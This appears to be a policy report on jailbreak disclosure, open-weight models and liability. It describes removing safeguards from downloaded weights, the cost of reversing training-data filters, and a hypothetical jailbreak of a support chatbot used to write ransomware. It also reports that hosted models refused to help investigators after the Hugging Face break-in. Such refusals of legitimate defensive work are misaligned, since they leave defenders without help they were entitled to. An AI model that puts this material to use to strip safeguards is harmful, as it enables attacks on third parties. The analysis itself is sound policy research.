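Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current system discourages reports that would make models safer. A capable researcher may refuse to sign a permanent NDA. Someone rejected by a programme has no safe way to report a jailbreak for biological weapons, and may post it on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

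They also object to developers grading the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. A company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to play down a successful attack. It may also prefer not to acknowledge a report, since a written record of a known weakness could help someone sue it later. They offer no direct evidence that SpaceXAI or any other company ignored a report for this reason, and an overworked safety team would explain the silence equally well.

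They want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and offer an independent appeal. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, and they could tell governments and other affected developers.

They propose an independent clearinghouse as a longer-term measure. It would receive each report, grade it by a common standard and alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the developers had time to respond, the researcher could publish and collect a bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks in each model and how long the repairs took.

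Sharing jailbreak reports between developers would help most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If a researcher finds one that works on four and reports it to a single developer under an NDA, that developer might block it within a week, while the other three could stay vulnerable for months without knowing. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information, but outsiders can't see how much they use the arrangement.

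A clearinghouse would also be a tempting target, because a thief could steal working jailbreaks for many models from one place. It would need excellent security and limits on which staff could see complete techniques. The proposal includes secure handling and checks on people who submit reports, but no explanation of how the clearinghouse would protect its own collection.

### Why jailbreaks differ from software flaws

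The proposal borrows from software security, where coordinated disclosure has worked for decades. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the vendor usually gets a few months to fix it before the finder publishes. Without that deadline, a vendor could keep the flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has managed this process since 1988, including for flaws that affect several vendors.

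The approach works well for software because a patch can usually remove the specific flaw. Once the patch is available, publishing details of the flaw helps defenders, and attackers can use them only against people who haven't installed it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has an advantage because it can update the safeguards for all its users at once.

Repairing a jailbreak is less final than patching software. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the retrained guard was noticeably weaker against altered versions of a known strategy than against the original. Publishing the original technique after the repair would give attackers a good starting point for finding variations, and the technique might still work on another company's model. A classifier trained to stop a jailbreak can also block legitimate users, as programmers found when Fable 5 returned in July, which a software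 patch rarely does.

Developers therefore have good reason to keep the exact prompts of serious jailbreaks secret for a long time, perhaps permanently for biological weapons, but this doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. A developer could reveal that a universal jailbreak existed, which field it affected, how long it took to find and how long it took to fix, without giving an attacker much help. Regulators, customers and courts could use those facts to compare developers.

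Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, so they disagree with the companies mainly about who else may know that a jailbreak exists, and less about techniques. Their position is stronger here, at least once the developer has had time to respond, because keeping a repaired jailbreak secret permanently does more for a company's reputation than for public safety.

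In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The tool can get a report to a developer, but no law requires the developer to respond.

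## Does responsibility change when others run or alter the model?

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights (its parameters) on servers that it or its cloud partners control, so every request has to pass Anthropic's safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, alter it and decide which safeguards to keep. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, reports that China has embraced such models and that researchers think this is closing its gap in AI capability with the United States.

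### Which safeguards survive a download?

A developer can publish a classifier or a linear probe alongside a model's weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. The developer also can't monitor accounts, because it never sees the requests. If someone later finds a serious jailbreak, the developer can train a better classifier, but it can't recall the copies or make anyone install the new classifier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

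Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so it comes with the download, but further training can remove it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that people had tuned to lack safeguards. Vicens, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reports that researchers found hundreds of running copies of open models with their guardrails removed in January 2026.

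An attacker with a private copy therefore doesn't need a jailbreak. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it found signs that the model resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. But CAISI added that anyone who hosts such a model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Jailbreak resistance still matters when a company hosts an open model for the public, because the company's users can only send prompts. Many open models give these companies only weak safeguards to build on. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covered 52 open and closed models, and even the most cautious open one refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts.

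### What can a developer do before releasing the weights?

A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that the resulting model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Hundreds of versions without refusals appeared after the release, as OpenAI had assumed in its test.

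Transformer objects that this standard is a moving target and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. If every developer accepts a model 10% more dangerous than the last one, ten releases multiply the danger by

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

even though no single release looked like a substantial increase. A fixed limit on what a model can do with its safeguards removed would avoid this problem.

A developer can also delay releasing the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards, as Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That gives defenders a head start, though two weeks is a short time to find and repair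 flaws. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It can enforce that limit on a model it hosts, but not when others run the model from published weights.

The remaining option is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all, by filtering it out of the training data.

### How well does filtering the training data work?

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tests this on models that learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their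 close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

One test asked the models to predict how mutations would affect a protein, then compared the predictions with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but by only 0.071 for a version trained with viral proteins filtered out. On other proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23. The filter was therefore selective, and its effect grew with model size. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and predictions for some other families hardly changed.

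The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences. This restored nearly all the lost performance at every size. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, which costs $47 to $79. The original training used about 315 billion tokens (here, mostly single amino acids), and recovery took at most 1.4 billion:

1.4 ÷ 315 = 0.4%

AISI calls the safeguard effective and selective, but not necessarily durable. The earlier *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) also found that further training could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding the missing data in their estimate, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are public. They also measured how well the models predict, but not how much harm someone could do with the predictions.

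Filtering has worked somewhat better for language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text related to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. By comparison, a few hundred steps are often enough to undo refusal training or to restore knowledge that a developer tried to delete after training. Anthropic reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) that filtering cut a model's score above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. If guessing earns 25% and an unfiltered model scores 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

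These results show that filtering is the most durable safeguard available for open weights, but only in comparison with alternatives that cost almost nothing to remove. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take about $50 of computing. Skill and data are larger obstacles, since an attacker would have to collect the dangerous text that the developer left out. AI may reduce both obstacles. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that a developer filtered out.

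Filtering also weakens the model for legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. A newer method is meant to avoid this by confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then cut that part out of the public version and keep a complete version for vetted users. Anthropic, which worked on the method with the company AE Studio, calls it promising.

### Should a developer answer for safeguards that others remove?

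The case for holding the developer responsible is that it chooses to release the weights knowing that people will remove the safeguards, since thousands of models altered this way are already public. It also can't withdraw the weights if it has misjudged the danger.

Writing for Anthropic in July 2026, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He didn't ask for a ban on open models, but he wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

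Supporters of open models also accept that developers lose control of the weights. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA also cited privacy as a benefit, since people can use an open model without sharing data with anyone else. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, *Media Monitor* reports.

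The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why defenders value access to models they can run themselves. Hosted models refused to help investigators, who turned to GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days. Because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own servers, no stolen credentials had to leave its systems. The company adds that the incident isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

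Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the letter's signatories sell the chips and hosting that open models need. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed, though, since OpenAI and Google signed and they also sell access to closed models.

The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams can find and fix more flaws than a few. Anthropic doubts that this holds in every field. Amodei fears that in biology, attackers could weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw and may be able to repair it within days.

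The answer therefore probably differs between fields, which supports the approach in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) of allowing openness where people can manage the risks. A developer whose model is later misused can justify the release if it tested the model without safeguards and found little danger, but not if it released a dangerous model and relied on refusal training.

### How much does a closed model's safeguard prevent?

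If an equally capable open model exists, an attacker blocked by Claude can download that model instead. In July 2026, AISI measured how long closed models stay ahead of open ones on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because there were fewer tests. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

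A safeguard on a closed model therefore delays attackers more than it stops them. Suppose that, without safeguards, a new model would add $30 million a month to the damage from cyberattacks, and that its safeguards prevent 90% of this until an open model catches up. Then

damage prevented = 0.9 × $30 million × months of lead

which gives $108 million for a lead of four months, $189 million for seven and $270 million for ten. The calculation leaves out the repairs that defenders make in the meantime, which can prevent damage long after the lead has gone. It also assumes that every attacker switches as soon as an open model is good enough. In reality, some won't have the skill or hardware to run one.

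Anthropic argued in the Fable 5 dispute that a jailbreak matters little if weaker models can do the same things. By that argument, a jailbreak of a new model may be serious in June but unimportant by December, if open models have gained the same abilities by then.

Open models may not keep pace with closed ones on the hardest tasks. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether they will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, performed significantly below the newest closed models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting real flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

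GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing exploits. A closed model's safeguards may therefore add little protection against one kind of misuse and a lot against another. AISI's estimate also covers only cyber tasks, so it isn't a reason to relax safeguards for biology.

### Hosts, modifiers and deployers

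How much a cloud host can do about misuse depends on the service it sells. A host that runs an open model and charges for each request can check every prompt with a classifier and close accounts. One that only rents out computers usually doesn't know what its customers' models generate. A site that stores weights for download can remove a version advertised as having no safeguards, but people keep the copies they already have. It is fair to expect more of a host that can see the prompts or has received a report of misuse.

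In the European Union, the company that releases a general-purpose model is its "provider" and has the AI Act duties described in the previous section. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a third of the Act's own threshold applies instead.

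This test measures how much computation a modification uses, not how dangerous the modified model is. Undoing the filter on the protein models took about 0.4% as many tokens as the original training, so a modification of that relative size would be about 75 times too small to make someone a provider. Removing refusals usually takes even less. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, but a person who removes every safeguard from an open model will almost never meet it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, also sees policy gaps in Europe's treatment of open models.

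The EU's new product-liability directive is better suited to cases where someone removes a model's safeguards. It treats a person as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it commercially. A modification can count as substantial because it increases the risk, however little computation it takes. However, the definition also refers to changes that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, so a modifier might argue that removing refusals doesn't count because every developer now foresees it. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably exempts many hobbyists. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software.

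Contracts usually move the risk towards the deployer, the company that builds a product on the model. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the software "as is", without warranties, and exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows. Meta's Llama licences also require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Companies that sell access to hosted models typically require customers to follow a usage policy and take responsibility for their own users.

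These terms settle which company pays, but they don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them. A promise to cover the developer's costs is worth only as much as the deployer can pay. If a court awards $10 million against the developer and the deployer has $1 million, the developer bears at least $9 million, even if the contract requires the deployer to cover the full award.

### A support chatbot without its guard model

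Suppose an online shop builds a customer-support chatbot on an open model and runs it on rented servers. The developer's documentation recommends adding a guard model, but the shop leaves it out to save money. A user jailbreaks the chatbot, gets help writing ransomware and uses it to lock a clinic's computers. A patient gets worse because treatment is delayed.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
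| --- | --- | --- |
| User | The jailbreak and the attack | Harm to the clinic and its patients |
| Shop | The guard model, the chatbot's permitted topics, logs and user accounts | That someone would try to jailbreak a public chatbot |
| Developer | Training, testing, the decision to release and the documentation | That some companies would ignore its recommendation |
| Server host | Whether to cut off the shop after a complaint | Almost nothing about this conversation |

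The user is most to blame. Among the companies, the shop could have prevented the jailbreak most easily. It had a written recommendation, and it could also have limited the chatbot to questions about orders and returns, which would have affected legitimate customers very little.

The developer's recommendation to install a guard counts in its favour but doesn't fully excuse it. If the model could give serious help with ransomware once its refusals were bypassed, the developer was relying on thousands of strangers to install the guard, and it knew some wouldn't. It could have included the guard in the standard installation, so that users would have to remove it deliberately. If the model offered no more help than older open models, the developer has a much stronger defence.

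The host did nothing wrong unless it ignored a warning. It would be more responsible if it had run the model itself and seen the prompts. If the shop had instead chosen a version whose refusals someone else had removed, that person would share the blame, and the shop's choice would be harder to justify.

The patient still has to show that the guard would probably have prevented the injury. Suppose it would have blocked the jailbreak with a probability of 90%, but there is a 70% chance that the blocked user would have got the same help from a private copy of the model. The chance that the guard would have prevented the attack is

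90% × 30% = 27%

which falls short of the usual standard of more likely than not. The shop could therefore escape liability even though it was careless, because the model it used was free for anyone to download.

The result would be different if the user had made the chatbot reveal other customers' addresses. A private copy of the model wouldn't contain them, so the user would have had no substitute. The guard would then have had the full 90% chance of preventing the harm. Responsibility for that leak would fall mainly on the shop, which chose to connect the chatbot to its customer records.
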